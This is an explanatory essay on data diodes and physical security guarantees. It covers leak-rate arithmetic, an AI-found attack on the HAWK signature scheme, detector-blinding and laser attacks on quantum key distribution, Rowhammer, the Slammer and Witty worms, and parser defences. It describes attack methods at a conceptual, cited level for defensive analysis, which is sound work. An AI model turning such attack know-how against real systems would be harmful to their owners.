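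The one-time pad is unconditionally secure. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. Suppose the message has three letters and the key shifts each letter by a random amount. An eavesdropper who intercepts "XMD" cannot tell whether the message was "now", "and", "the" or any other three letters, because each has a key that turns it into "XMD", and every key is equally likely. In the terms used above, I(S; Y) = 0. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), asked how well a cipher holds up against an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower", and proved that the pad gives away nothing. Few people use it, because delivering such long keys safely is about as hard as delivering the messages safely.

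Ordinary encryption uses short keys. As Diffie and Hellman explain, the encrypted message then contains enough information to determine both the original message and the key, and only the amount of computation needed to find them protects them. I(S; Y) is large from the start, so the data-processing inequality doesn't help the defender. Public-key systems cannot avoid this, because the public key determines the private one and an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possibility. Nobody has proved that there is no quicker method. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

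Diffie and Hellman called a cipher "quasi secure" if an efficient attack on it exists but nobody can feasibly find it. They saw essentially no practical difference between such a cipher and a secure one, but whether finding the attack is feasible depends on who is looking for it.

In July 2026, a new attack weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme in which the owner of a private key signs documents and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. HAWK was a candidate for a quantum-resistant US standard, and it had passed two rounds of expert review and entered the third in May. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this area, and mostly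 gave advice on organising the work.

HAWK's public key describes a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The scheme's security depended on how hard it is to find a hidden relationship between that lattice and a much simpler one. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the private key easier to recover, but they had not settled whether an attacker could find one until the model did. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that an attacker can use this symmetry to replace the original problem with a search for the shortest step between points in a lattice of about half the dimension (257 for HAWK-512).

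| Version | Estimated cost of recovering a key, before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a deliberately weak test version) | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | About 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | About 4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | About 10³² times |

Anthropic describes this as cutting the scheme's key strength in half, which is a slight overstatement, since the exponents fell by between 28% and 41%. The smallest version can now be broken in a few hours on one server, but breaking HAWK-512 would still take about ten million years on a machine doing a billion billion operations a second. The designers nevertheless withdrew HAWK the day after the attack appeared. They explain on the Hawk website that the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive with other schemes.

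A HAWK public key published in June 2026 contained the same information in August. The only change was that somebody now knew a better f. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, the attack applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

This does not mean that every computational guarantee is about to fail. *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of HAWK's own lattices, not the general problem behind them, and Straznickas and Weis say that it does not carry over to the related scheme Falcon. The same AI model also improved the best attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. That version has 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's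 choice. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* gives a plausible reason for the difference, which is that public-key schemes need neat mathematical structure that gives an attacker more to exploit, while designers can make shared-key ciphers as messy as they like.

An attacker's intelligence doesn't help against either a perfect diode or a one-time pad, but the diode has the advantage that nothing crosses it in the blocked direction for an eavesdropper to record. A message encrypted with a one-time pad reveals nothing without the key, but an eavesdropper can record it and read it if the key later leaks. With ordinary encryption, a better attack invented later could also expose recorded messages.

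### A link that leaks a little

A real one-way link may still let some information out. Suppose it lets out no more than 0.01 bits per second. A 256-bit encryption key would take at least 25,600 seconds to escape, or about 7 hours. A one-terabyte file, which is 8 trillion bits, would take about 25 million years. The table compares this rate with the 6.1 bits per second that researchers reported for circuit boards on a shared power supply, and it ignores the errors in that channel.

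| What leaks | Size in bits | At 0.01 bits per second | At 6.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes or no | 1 | 100 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | 7 hours | 42 seconds |
| A 2,000-character message | 16,000 | 18.5 days | 44 minutes |
| A one-terabyte file | 8 trillion | 25 million years | 42,000 years |

The capacity of such a link is the highest rate at which anyone can send information through it with as few errors as they like. For a simple noisy channel, capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output across all input distributions.

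Skill helps an attacker get close to the channel's capacity. If the receiver misreads 11% of flashes at random, the capacity is half a bit per flash. A crude attacker might send every bit of a 256-bit key 11 times and let the receiver take a majority vote. This needs 2,816 flashes and still leaves about a 12% chance that at least one bit of the key is wrong. A better error-correcting code could use fewer flashes, but no code can send the key reliably with many fewer than 512.

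Venkataramanan (2015), in *Channel Coding Converse*, sets out the two ingredients of the proof. The data-processing inequality is one, since the receiver's decoding is just another f. The other is Fano's inequality, which relates the receiver's remaining uncertainty to the chance of a mistake. Together they give a simple bound for a random message of k bits sent through a channel that can carry C bits in the available time:

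chance of error ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/k

Someone who tries to send 1,000 bits through a channel that can carry 500 will therefore fail at least about half the time, even with the best possible code. In practice, they would almost always fail.

Capacity limits how many bits an attacker can send, but not how useful those bits are. If a competent attacker controlled a computer on the protected network and already had an encrypted copy of the terabyte file, they would send the key instead of the file. They could even stop after 200 bits, 5.6 hours in, and try the remaining 2⁵⁶ possibilities on their own computers. An intelligent attacker can also compress a message, or search a million documents for the one sentence that matters. This is why Jones and Bowersox's refusal to allow even a single reverse bit makes sense. Intelligence becomes irrelevant only when the capacity is exactly zero, because a cleverer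 attacker can do more damage with the same leak.

One group of researchers measured the rate of 6.1 bits per second using their own transmitter, receiver and code. This shows that the channel's capacity is at least about that high, after allowing for errors, but somebody with better equipment might go faster. An engineer who wants an upper limit has to derive it from the strength of the signal, the noise and the speed at which the parts can respond. Few owners of a data diode are likely to have such an analysis for their own installation.

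### One link or a whole installation

The data-processing inequality is a theorem, but I(S; Y) = 0 is a claim about a particular building with its cables, power supplies, computers and staff, and that claim can be false. Goguen and Meseguer describe four steps towards a secure system: finding out what its users need, expressing those needs as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They call only the last step "purely mathematical". They also acknowledge that users can presumably get information in ways outside the system, which their model does not attempt to describe.

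Their notation can distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse. Let A be the set of commands that use the one-way link. "Nothing returns through this link" means that deleting the insiders' commands in A would change nothing that outsiders see. "Nothing returns" means that deleting all of the insiders' commands would change nothing that outsiders see. The second claim implies the first, but not the reverse. If an insider copies a report to a USB stick and hands it to a visitor, the report gets out without any command in A, even though the diode has worked perfectly.

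The claim about the link is supported by Stevens's two conditions, which concern only a few parts. No fibre runs back, and nobody has tampered with the receiving transceiver. To support the claim about the whole installation, an inspector would need a complete list of the ways anything inside could affect anything outside. No theorem supplies that list, and an attacker needs only one way that the inspector missed.

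Testing gives only limited assurance that a secret is not leaking. Suppose a tester records the signals leaving a building, analyses them with some method f and finds no trace of the secret. At best, this shows that I(S; f(Y)) is close to zero for that method and those signals. Under the data-processing inequality, I(S; Y) can be larger, so an attacker with better sensors or a better method might find what the tester missed.

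## Have other security guarantees based on physics held up?

Sellers of data diodes often argue that a product is safe simply because of a law of physics. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* lists several ways owners can undermine a diode, then concludes that malware cannot get past a properly installed one "without bypassing physics itself". Research papers sometimes make the same argument. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) attributes the one-way property to "a certain physical law" and says it is physically impossible to make such a device carry data backwards.

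Quantum key distribution (QKD) is the best test of this reasoning because its guarantee also comes from physics, companies sell it, and researchers have spent more than twenty years trying to break it. *Pulsed laser attack at 1061 nm potentially compromises quantum key distribution* (Ponosova, Zhluktova and colleagues, 2025) counts nearly 30 attack strategies that researchers have demonstrated against QKD equipment.

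### How quantum key distribution works

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two people create a shared secret key by sending single photons, the particles of light. The sender is usually called Alice, the receiver Bob and the eavesdropper Eve. In the most common scheme, Alice encodes each random bit in one of two ways, and Bob measures each photon in one of two corresponding ways, both choosing at random. Afterwards they announce which ways they used, but not the bits, and keep only the bits for which their choices matched. Eve also has to guess which way to measure each photon, and a wrong guess destroys the original encoding. If she measures every photon and sends on replacements, about a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep will disagree. They compare a sample, notice the errors and discard the key. More computing power doesn't help Eve, so in theory the guarantee holds however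 intelligent she is.

### Blinding the detectors

Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, took control of the detectors in two commercial systems, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ Technologies' QPN 5505. Both used avalanche photodiodes, light sensors that detect single photons only while their voltage is above a certain level. Below that level, their current rises in proportion to the light, and the detector registers a "click" only if the light is bright.

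The researchers shone a steady laser beam into Bob's equipment. The light made extra current flow through a resistor in the detector's power supply, which kept the sensor's voltage below the level needed to detect a single photon. Less than a thousandth of a watt was enough to blind every detector in both systems. Removing the resistor would not have protected Clavis2, because a few thousandths of a watt also heat the sensor, and a warmer sensor needs a higher voltage to detect photons.

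Eve can then choose Bob's results. She intercepts each photon, measures it and sends Bob a bright pulse that encodes what she found. If Bob measures the same way Eve did, the whole pulse lands on one detector, which clicks. If he measures the other way, the pulse splits equally between two detectors and neither clicks. For perfect control, the power that always triggers either detector must be less than twice the power that never triggers either. In Clavis2 these figures were 932 and 647 microwatts, well within the limit.

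Eve already knows every bit that Bob records, and her attack adds no extra errors that would reveal her. Bob misses half of her pulses, but a normal system loses more than half of its photons anyway. Alice and Bob then correct errors and shorten their key over a public channel, so Eve can listen, apply the same steps and obtain the entire final key. An earlier attack on a modified commercial system yielded only partial information about the key, in 4% of attempts.

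Lydersen and colleagues showed that they could control the detectors in both products, and published a design for an eavesdropping device that used off-the-shelf parts. They did not build the complete device for either product. They reported that one of this kind had already worked on a 290-metre experimental system, and saw little point in building another.

This attack is consistent with quantum theory. Eve disturbs Alice's photons as the theory predicts, but those photons never reach Bob, and his detectors can no longer register single photons. The security proofs are still valid, but they assume that each click is a genuine quantum measurement, and bright light made that assumption false.

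ID Quantique introduced countermeasures after the researchers told it about the problem. Lydersen and colleagues thought that a power meter at Bob's entrance, an apparently adequate defence against blinding, would have to become part of the security proof and might miss some faint control pulses. Measurement-device-independent QKD was a more thorough response because it removed the need to trust the detectors. The measurement happens at a relay between the two users, and the key stays secret even if Eve operates the relay. *From Fundamental Dynamics to Applied Cryptography* (2026), a thesis on such systems, credits the blinding attacks with inspiring the design.

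### Lasers that damage protective parts

Alice's equipment still has to be trustworthy in these newer systems. It often contains an attenuator, which dims laser pulses to roughly the level of single photons. If Eve sends a powerful laser beam back up the fibre, she can damage the attenuator so that it dims the pulses less, and the extra photons leak information about the key. *Laser damage attack against optical attenuators in quantum key distribution* (2019) concluded that none of the attenuators tested could confidently be called robust. It also warned that a monitor for incoming light might not be enough, since a strong enough laser can destroy the monitor too.

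Many systems therefore have an isolator at Alice's exit. An isolator is the optical part most like a diode, because it passes light forwards and blocks nearly all light travelling backwards. It rotates the light's polarisation, the direction in which the light wave vibrates, so that light travelling backwards meets a filter at the wrong angle. The amount of rotation depends on temperature.

In *Protecting fiber-optic quantum key distribution sources against light-injection attacks*, Ponosova, Ruzhitskaya and colleagues (2022) tested five isolators and three circulators, which are related parts, with a continuous laser of up to 6.7 watts. The laser made every part let more light through backwards, by factors of between about 30 and 2,800. The isolators lost at most 22% of the light travelling forwards, so the system could have kept running. Two isolators eventually burned out and failed safely,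 blocking light in both directions. The researchers recommended adding a sacrificial isolator at the exit and leaving it out of the security calculation.

In their 2025 paper, they tested two samples of an isolator model that should let back no more than about 1 part in 320,000 of the light. They used short pulses at a wavelength the isolators were not designed for.

| Isolator | Laser | Light let back before | During exposure | Afterwards |
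|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 paper, worst isolator | Continuous, 3.4 W | 1 part in 1.6 million | 1 in 580 | Destroyed later at 3.8 W |
| 2025 paper, sample 1 | Pulses averaging 1.16 W | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 630 | 1 in 115,000 after 1–3 days |
| 2025 paper, sample 2 | Shorter pulses averaging 0.017 W | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 39,000 | Recovered within 0.01 seconds |
| 2025 paper, sample 2 | Pulses averaging 1.16 W | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,300 after 1–3 days |

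The most worrying result came from the weakest laser, which pushed the isolator outside its specification with about a forty-fifth of the average power that longer pulses needed for a similar effect. The isolator stayed at room temperature and passed light forwards normally, so a monitor designed to catch strong continuous beams might miss the attack. But this is one measurement on one sample, which the researchers had already exposed to stronger pulses. Ponosova and colleagues also overstate how well the permanently damaged isolators still worked. A few days later, Sample 2 passed only about 3% of the light in the forward direction, which Alice and Bob might well notice. The researchers acknowledge that they did not carry out a full eavesdropping attack.

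Manufacturers have been adapting to such results. The quantum key distribution (QKD) company QRate, for example, puts two isolators in series at the sender's exit. But *Preparing a commercial quantum key distribution system for certification against implementation loopholes* (2023) found that the receiver in the same system had no protection against laser damage.

### What security agencies concluded

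The US National Security Agency (NSA) does not support using quantum key distribution (QKD) to protect national security systems. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* describes QKD's security as "highly implementation-dependent rather than assured by laws of physics". The agency adds that the equipment is very difficult to validate because cryptography tolerates far less error than most physical engineering.

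In *Quantum networking technologies* (August 2025), the NCSC rules out support for quantum key distribution (QKD) in British government and military applications. It accepts that QKD has provable security "given a model of operation", but says it is still a challenge to build versions that can withstand well-resourced attackers. French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies issued a joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* in January 2024. According to a slide presentation summarising the paper (Hemmert, 2024), the agencies consider QKD insufficiently mature, partly because it lacks standard protocols and comprehensive security proofs under realistic conditions.

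These agencies also object to QKD for reasons unrelated to hacked detectors. It needs special equipment and does not establish who is at the other end of the line, and they think newer encryption software will protect against quantum computers more cheaply. NCSC does advise some operators to consider hardware-enforced one-way links, so it doesn't object to physical guarantees in general.

Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), an independent study for the UK government, drew on interviews with 38 experts. It found QKD in use only for research, testbeds and pilots. The interviewees accepted that real systems depart from the theoretical proof, but attributed this to the technology's stage of development and saw no fundamental flaw. Some optimism is to be expected, since about a quarter of them worked for suppliers of QKD systems or components.

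### A camera light and a memory chip

Apple wired the indicator light on its early built-in iSight webcams to prevent the camera from recording while the light was off. One signal on a shared wire put the image sensor on standby and turned the light off. The opposite signal woke the sensor and turned the light on, and no program could send both signals at once.

However, the image sensor had a setting that made it ignore the standby signal. In *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway (2014) reprogrammed the camera's internal processor to change this setting. They could then send the standby signal, which turned the light off while the sensor kept recording. An ordinary program could do this without administrator rights. *iSeeYou* demonstrated the attack only on the first generation of these cameras, which Apple used until about 2008, and made no claim about later ones.

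The wire worked as Apple intended, but software could change how the part it connected to responded. A diode whose direction depends on a chip's configuration, such as the one Dahlstrom and Taylor describe, could have the same weakness.

Rowhammer is a flaw in ordinary computer memory, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell. Software relies on the hardware to keep the cells separate. But if a program accesses one row of cells often enough, cells in neighbouring rows can lose their charge before the memory next refreshes it, and their bits change. Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that they could cause such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015, researchers at Google used Rowhammer to give an ordinary program control of a computer's operating system.

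This case is uncomfortable for defenders of data diodes because the attacker needs only software. The program uses the hardware, without rewiring it, in an unusual pattern until an electrical effect that designers had treated as negligible becomes large enough to matter. Memory cells are vulnerable partly because they are packed closely together, whereas the two halves of a diode can sit on separate boards. The nearest equivalent in a diode is probably a shared power supply.

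### The device and the model

The laws of physics held in all of these cases, but the devices did not match the models people used to reason about them. People modelled QKD detectors without considering how they behave in bright light, and isolators without considering pulses at the wrong wavelength. The camera's designers overlooked a setting, and programmers treated neighbouring memory cells as independent when they were not.

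The proof protected Alice and Bob only against attackers who stayed within its assumptions, so an attacker's skill still mattered. However skilled she was, Eve could not measure a photon without risking a disturbance. But she could make Bob's detectors stop responding to photons, and realising this took considerable skill.

### Is a missing part different?

Defenders of data diodes can fairly reply that a diode depends only on certain parts being absent, while a QKD proof depends on a detector behaving in a particular way under every kind of light an attacker might send. An inspector can look for a laser or a fibre, but cannot tell by looking at a photodiode how it will respond to every combination of brightness, timing and wavelength.

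Gleeson and Donovan's *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode* supports this. They built a diode for an Australian nuclear research organisation and found that the transmitting and receiving sides of a pluggable fibre transceiver are visibly different once it is taken apart, and that they have separate circuits. Stevens's second condition therefore looks easier to check than the lookalike parts in the mint tin suggested, at least for an engineer willing to open the transceiver.

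They warn that copper network equipment is different because many network sockets can swap their transmitting and receiving pins automatically, so that people don't have to choose the right cable. An engineer who cuts the return wires may therefore leave a pair that can work in either direction, and nobody can tell by looking at the socket.

The designer of a privacy system called Grokya ran into a similar problem. *Grokya* (2016) describes a first prototype in which a single wire ran from the transmit pin of one small computer to the receive pin of another, with no return wire. It worked as intended in early tests. But software could in theory reverse the roles of the two pins, so two compromised computers could have used the same wire to send data backwards. The second prototype added a chip between the computers to prevent this.

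A data diode's fibre is also usually less exposed than QKD's. QKD has to work even if Eve controls the fibre, which may run for many kilometres outside Alice and Bob's control. A diode's fibre is often a short cable in a locked room, and an attacker on the internet cannot shine a laser into it. Ordinary diodes also have no isolator to damage. The laser results would matter more for a product that used an isolator to make a two-way strand one-way, and even an undamaged isolator lets a little light back.

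When a diode carries data into a protected network, the owner of the outside network may control the sending end and be able to attach equipment to it. In a Trojan-horse attack on quantum key distribution (QKD), the attacker shines light into the sender's equipment and learns its settings from the reflection. A similar attack on a diode would not need a light source at the receiving end, because the attacker would supply the light. Any argument that relies on the receiver having no light source therefore has to account for light from the other end. The attack would still need something at the receiving end that could vary the reflection, and software to control it. An ordinary receiver has no obvious means of doing this, and there seems to be no published attempt.

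### Has anyone reversed a data diode?

In 2015, Scott wrote that there were "no reported cases" of anyone bypassing or exploiting data diodes to enable two-way traffic. He listed this as a strength in a table, without a citation or any explanation of how he had checked. At least one later reference work repeats the claim but cites only Scott.

The statement is no longer literally true, because researchers have since reported bypasses. Gleeson and Donovan got commands into a network behind a diode that only let data out by hiding a device with a mobile phone module inside a computer. With the diode carrying data out, the attacker could then communicate in both directions. Archer News' *Trying to break the “unbreakable”* reports another bypass, by Monta Elkins, a researcher at FoxGuard Solutions, who built a model nuclear plant with his own diode, infected the computers on both sides and made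 them communicate by radio. The diode makers Owl and Waterfall told Archer News that their products were not vulnerable to this, and a third company, Advenica, said it had taken such attacks into account in its design.

Neither attack sent anything backwards through the diode's fibre. Scott's statement still appears to be correct if it is narrowed to say that nobody has publicly reversed the light path of an optical diode with no return hardware.

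Some products sold as diodes may be easier to reverse. *Leaky Diode*, a free tool from a developer known as secnot, tests whether a supposed diode leaks data. One of its methods varies the delay before a connection closes, and the other varies how fast data flows. At the default speed of about one byte a minute, leaking a 32-byte encryption key would take roughly half an hour. Both methods work only if the sending side can detect something about how the receiving side responds, so they should fail on a link with no return hardware. The tool's description is not evidence that any particular product leaks.

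The value of a clean record depends on how likely a successful attack was to become public. Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that data can travel backwards through a certain type of diode. If researchers had a 95% chance of finding and publishing such a flaw if it existed, the lack of any published report lowers the estimate to about 5%. With only a 20% chance of finding and publishing it, the estimate drops only to 44%.

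The true figure is probably closer to the lower one for commercial products. A community of physicists publishes attacks on QKD, but data diodes have no comparable group. Many commercial models cost too much for a curious researcher to buy, and their scarcity, which Scott counted as a strength, also makes it less likely that anyone would have discovered a flaw. A spy agency that found a way through a diode would have good reason to keep it secret. Elkins told Archer News that he would expect intelligence agencies to have people working on such techniques.

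Cost doesn't explain the lack of reports about simple home-made diodes. A laboratory could give a skilled team control of the software on both sides, and later of the equipment at the outside end, and publish what the team tried. Even if the team failed to reverse the diode, owners would learn more from the test than from the current lack of reports. Until then, the best reason to believe that an optical diode cannot be reversed is the analysis of its parts, which applies only to diodes that contain those parts.

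## What harm can still travel in the permitted direction?

An attacker who cannot reverse a data diode can still send data through it in the permitted direction. On an inward link, this data reaches computers on the protected network, which must process it. Stevens warned that hostile code arriving this way can destroy or alter data, even though it cannot leak any back. He saw the same risk in any other way of importing data.

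The noninterference equation does not rule out harm in the permitted direction. The owner of an inward link wants outsiders to affect what insiders see. A weather report, for example, has to change what is on their screens to be useful. The effect depends on what outsiders send, and a more skilful attacker can choose more harmful data.

### Taking over a computer that only listens

Stevens was thinking mainly of programs that somebody runs, and of documents with macros, which are small programs embedded in a file. Those attacks usually need a person to open something, but others need only a computer that is listening for incoming data.

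A program that receives a message uses code called a parser to work out how long the message is, where each part begins and what the parts mean. In one common kind of parser flaw, a buffer overflow, the program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a message and then copies in a longer one. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may include the values that determine what the computer does next. A carefully built message can then make the computer run part of the message as a program. Nobody has to click on anything, and the attacker doesn't need a reply.

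### Slammer and Witty

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 computers in July 2001, spent most of its time waiting, because it had to send each potential victim a connection request and receive a reply before it could send itself. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that Slammer skipped this step. The whole worm fitted into one small packet, which it sent to random addresses without checking whether a computer was there.

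Witty worked in a similar way a year later, but it attacked firewalls and monitoring programs made by Internet Security Systems. It exploited a flaw in the code these products used to inspect chat messages.

| | Slammer (January 2003) | Witty (March 2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacked | Microsoft's SQL Server database | Security products that inspect traffic |
| Size of the worm | 376 bytes | 637 bytes |
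| Size of each packet | 404 bytes | 796 to 1,307 bytes |
| Computers infected | At least 75,000 | About 12,000 |
| Speed | 90% of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes | Most vulnerable computers within 45 minutes |
| How long a fix had been available | About six months | One day |
| Deliberate damage | None | Overwrote random parts of the disk |

Slammer spread quickly because it didn't wait for replies. A companion report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), found that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. At that rate, one infected computer would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but the worm soon slowed itself down by clogging the networks it was using. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone caused cash machine failures and cancelled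 flights, and disrupted data entry for an emergency call centre in Washington state.

The Witty worm was designed to damage the computers it infected. According to *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004), each infected computer sent 20,000 copies of the worm, wrote about 65 kilobytes of junk to a random place on its disk, and started again. Within twelve hours, half of the infected computers had stopped transmitting, mostly because the worm had crashed them. The victims were more careful than average, since they had all installed security software, and the worm got in through that software.

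Slammer seems to have died out. *Slammer* (2023), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that about 300 systems received no copies in several weeks of listening. But attackers can still use the same method against any listening program with a suitable flaw.

### Would a data diode have stopped them?

A diode would not have stopped either worm, because it carries packets whatever they contain and both worms used UDP, a protocol that needs no replies. One-way transfer software uses UDP for the same reason. Code Red would have failed on a bare diode because the victim's reply could not have got back. But a unidirectional gateway has proxy hosts that supply the replies the diode blocks, so an attack that needs a connection may still get through if the gateway passes on the contents unchanged.

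The software around the diode would probably have stopped Slammer. A packet meant for a database can do harm only if it reaches one, and a receiving proxy host normally accepts only messages from its own transfer program. Stevens also recommended a packet filter that drops everything else. However, the transfer program has a parser too, and someone targeting that particular network would write an attack for that parser. Some transfer programs have a lot of code to search for flaws. Lidi, for example, relies on nearly 890,000 lines of third-party code.

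NCSC suggests using diodes to bring logs and recordings of network traffic into an isolated network for security monitoring. This is sensible because the monitoring system can watch the outside network without exposing itself to intruders who need a reply. But Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, note that the Witty worm could infect some products that were only watching a link, even when the packet was addressed to another computer. A diode that fed live traffic to one of those products would have delivered the worm to it. A packet filter could not have helped much, because the monitor is supposed to see all the traffic.

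The diode would still have stopped the infected monitor from sending the worm back out through the link or revealing what it had recorded. But the worm could have ruined the monitor's disk and attacked any other vulnerable computer on the isolated network.

That second danger is worse when the protected network is out of date. Slammer spread six months after Microsoft released a fix, and NCSC warns that many industrial systems are difficult to update. An owner who treats the diode as a substitute for updates leaves old flaws that a malicious packet can exploit if it gets through.

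### The cost of attacking blind

The one-way link still handicaps attackers because they cannot use it to scout the network or see the results of an attack. Unless they have some other way to find out what happened, they cannot correct an attack that fails.

Worms make up for this by sending many packets. Only about one internet address in 360,000 belonged to a computer that Witty could infect, but each infected computer sent hundreds of packets a second on average, and a miss did not set the worm back. Slammer and Witty both spread widely despite programming errors that they could not detect or correct. Moore and colleagues found two mistakes in Slammer's random number generator, which meant that each copy tried only some of the internet's addresses. Kumar and colleagues calculated that Witty could never reach about 10% of addresses.

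An attacker with one target cannot rely on numbers in the same way. Suppose a receiving computer has one of 20 equally likely configurations, and the attacker has prepared a different message for each. The right message gives the attacker control of the computer. Each wrong one has a 20% chance of halting it, and once it halts, no further attempt can succeed. The attacker sends all 20 messages in random order.

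The right message is equally likely to be in any position. If it is third, for example, the attacker reaches it only if the computer survives two wrong messages, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Averaging over every position gives the chance of success with n possible configurations:

chance of success = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / (0.2 × n)

For 20 configurations, this is about 25%. If the attacker can rule out all but three, it rises to about 81%. The last column of the table shows the results for a more fragile computer that halts after half of the wrong messages.

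| Configurations left to try | Success if 20% of wrong messages halt the computer | Success if 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 20% |
| 3 | 81% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

These numbers are invented, but they show how intelligence can improve an attacker's chances. A good investigator may learn from job adverts or a supplier's publicity which product the target uses, then buy the same product and rehearse on it, with all the feedback that the diode blocks from the real target. They can also design messages that are less likely to halt the computer when they are wrong. If only 5% of wrong messages halt it, the chance of success is 64% even with all 20 configurations still possible. The diode has not failed in any of these cases, and the attacker has learned nothing through it.

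A failed takeover can also satisfy an attacker who only wants to cause disruption. In the example with 20 configurations, the attacker takes over the receiving computer 25% of the time and halts it the other 75%. Halting it stops only the incoming data, but losing that data may be a nuisance or an emergency, depending on who needs it.

The owner can make blind attacks harder by treating every crash as suspicious. If a halted receiver restarts automatically, the attacker gets another try, and in the example they would always succeed eventually. Automatic restarts are still tempting because one-way software can also get stuck without an attacker. When a transfer failed, lidi's receiving program never exited, so Story and den Besten had to set a timer to stop it after 60 seconds. In one of their UDPcast trials, the receiver waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet.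 Investigating every such failure by hand makes the link safer but less reliable.

An attacker who has captured a computer on the receiving side of the diode can send it more instructions, but cannot see what it finds or whether it carried them out. Their program has to cope by itself with whatever is on the network. This hardly matters for wiping disks, but an attack that needs to adjust one machine in a plant at the right moment is much harder to write in advance.

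Planted code may also need a signal to trigger it, and a harmless input can supply one. Jones and Bowersox worried that hidden code in a voting machine could use the clock to behave properly during tests and cheat on election day. They proposed putting a data diode inside the machine. The part that collects votes could then send records to the event log, which needs the clock to timestamp them, but could not read the clock itself.

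### Filters, scanners and bans on imported code

One way to make an inward link safer is to check everything that arrives for viruses. Stevens suggested this, but said that such software could not offer as much assurance as the one-way hardware. Virus checkers are good at recognising known attacks, which less skilled attackers are likely to use, but are less reliable against new ones.

A scanner can also become the target, because it has to parse every file an attacker sends. Witty's victims had this problem with their firewalls. Toussaint's product runs more than ten scanning engines, which makes it more likely that one will recognise a hostile file, but also means more than ten sets of parsers that might have flaws. The scanner's location therefore matters. If it runs outside the diode, an attacker who takes it over can let bad files through but has not yet entered the protected network.

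For owners who face a serious threat, Stevens suggested the stricter approach of refusing to run anything that comes through the link. New Zealand's government security manual has a similar rule. Its chapter *Content Filtering* (GCSB, 2025) requires agencies to block all executable files and active content from entering classified systems. This works well against programs that a user might run by mistake, but it is harder to enforce than it sounds, because many ordinary document formats can contain active content and the software that looks for it needs a parser.

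A ban on imported code also does not stop a worm like Slammer, which looked like a message to a database and ran without an administrator's permission. Software updates are executable files, so the owner must either exempt them from the ban or bring them in by another route, and an attacker can target either.

### Simple formats and verified parsers

A better defence against flaws in parsers is to simplify the data they have to read. If a link carries only temperature readings, each message can be a fixed number of digits, and the receiver can discard anything else. A parser for such a format may need only a few dozen lines of code. An expert can check that much code completely, which nobody can do for a word processor.

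To count as what NCSC calls a cross-domain design, a system must at least have hardware that checks the structure of untrusted content, so that malformed data is less likely to reach a vulnerable software parser. NCSC does not consider a diode enough if the content is cleaned up only by software on the more trusted side.

*Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, by Cliche, Brock and colleagues, describes hardware of this kind. The group includes Dahlstrom and Taylor, whose diode also uses a reconfigurable chip. The group's checker handles JSON, a text format that stores data as named values, which can be nested. A program turns a formal grammar, a complete set of rules for valid JSON, into a circuit. The circuit reads each message in order, tracks which brackets are still open, and drops any message that breaks the rules.

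The checker blocks attacks that depend on malformed messages or on data hidden between valid fields. It cannot detect a valid message that is false or unsafe to act on. For example, a well-formed JSON message could set a pump to ten times its normal speed. The speed tests used only valid messages, so they did not measure how well the checker stops invalid ones. The parser is also slow. It ran at 24 megabits per second in earlier work by members of the group, and at that rate it would take about 42 seconds to check the gigabit that Story and den Besten sent in two or three seconds. That is fast enough for sensor readings and compressed video, but not for large backups.

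Some systems have to use complicated formats because other equipment already uses them. *VUPER* (2026) addresses one of these, an encoding called UPER that saves space by packing values into individual bits. Existing UPER parsers have had critical vulnerabilities. VUPER takes a description of the format and generates a parser, along with a computer-checked proof that encoding a message and then decoding it returns the original. The parser is also meant to reject every malformed message.

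For the code it covers, a proof like this is much stronger evidence than testing because, like the diode's guarantee, it applies even to messages that nobody has thought of trying. But it does not cover the rest of the computer. The network card's software handles each packet before it reaches the verified parser, and another program acts on the parsed values afterwards. An attacker who cannot find a flaw in the parser will look for one in that other software.

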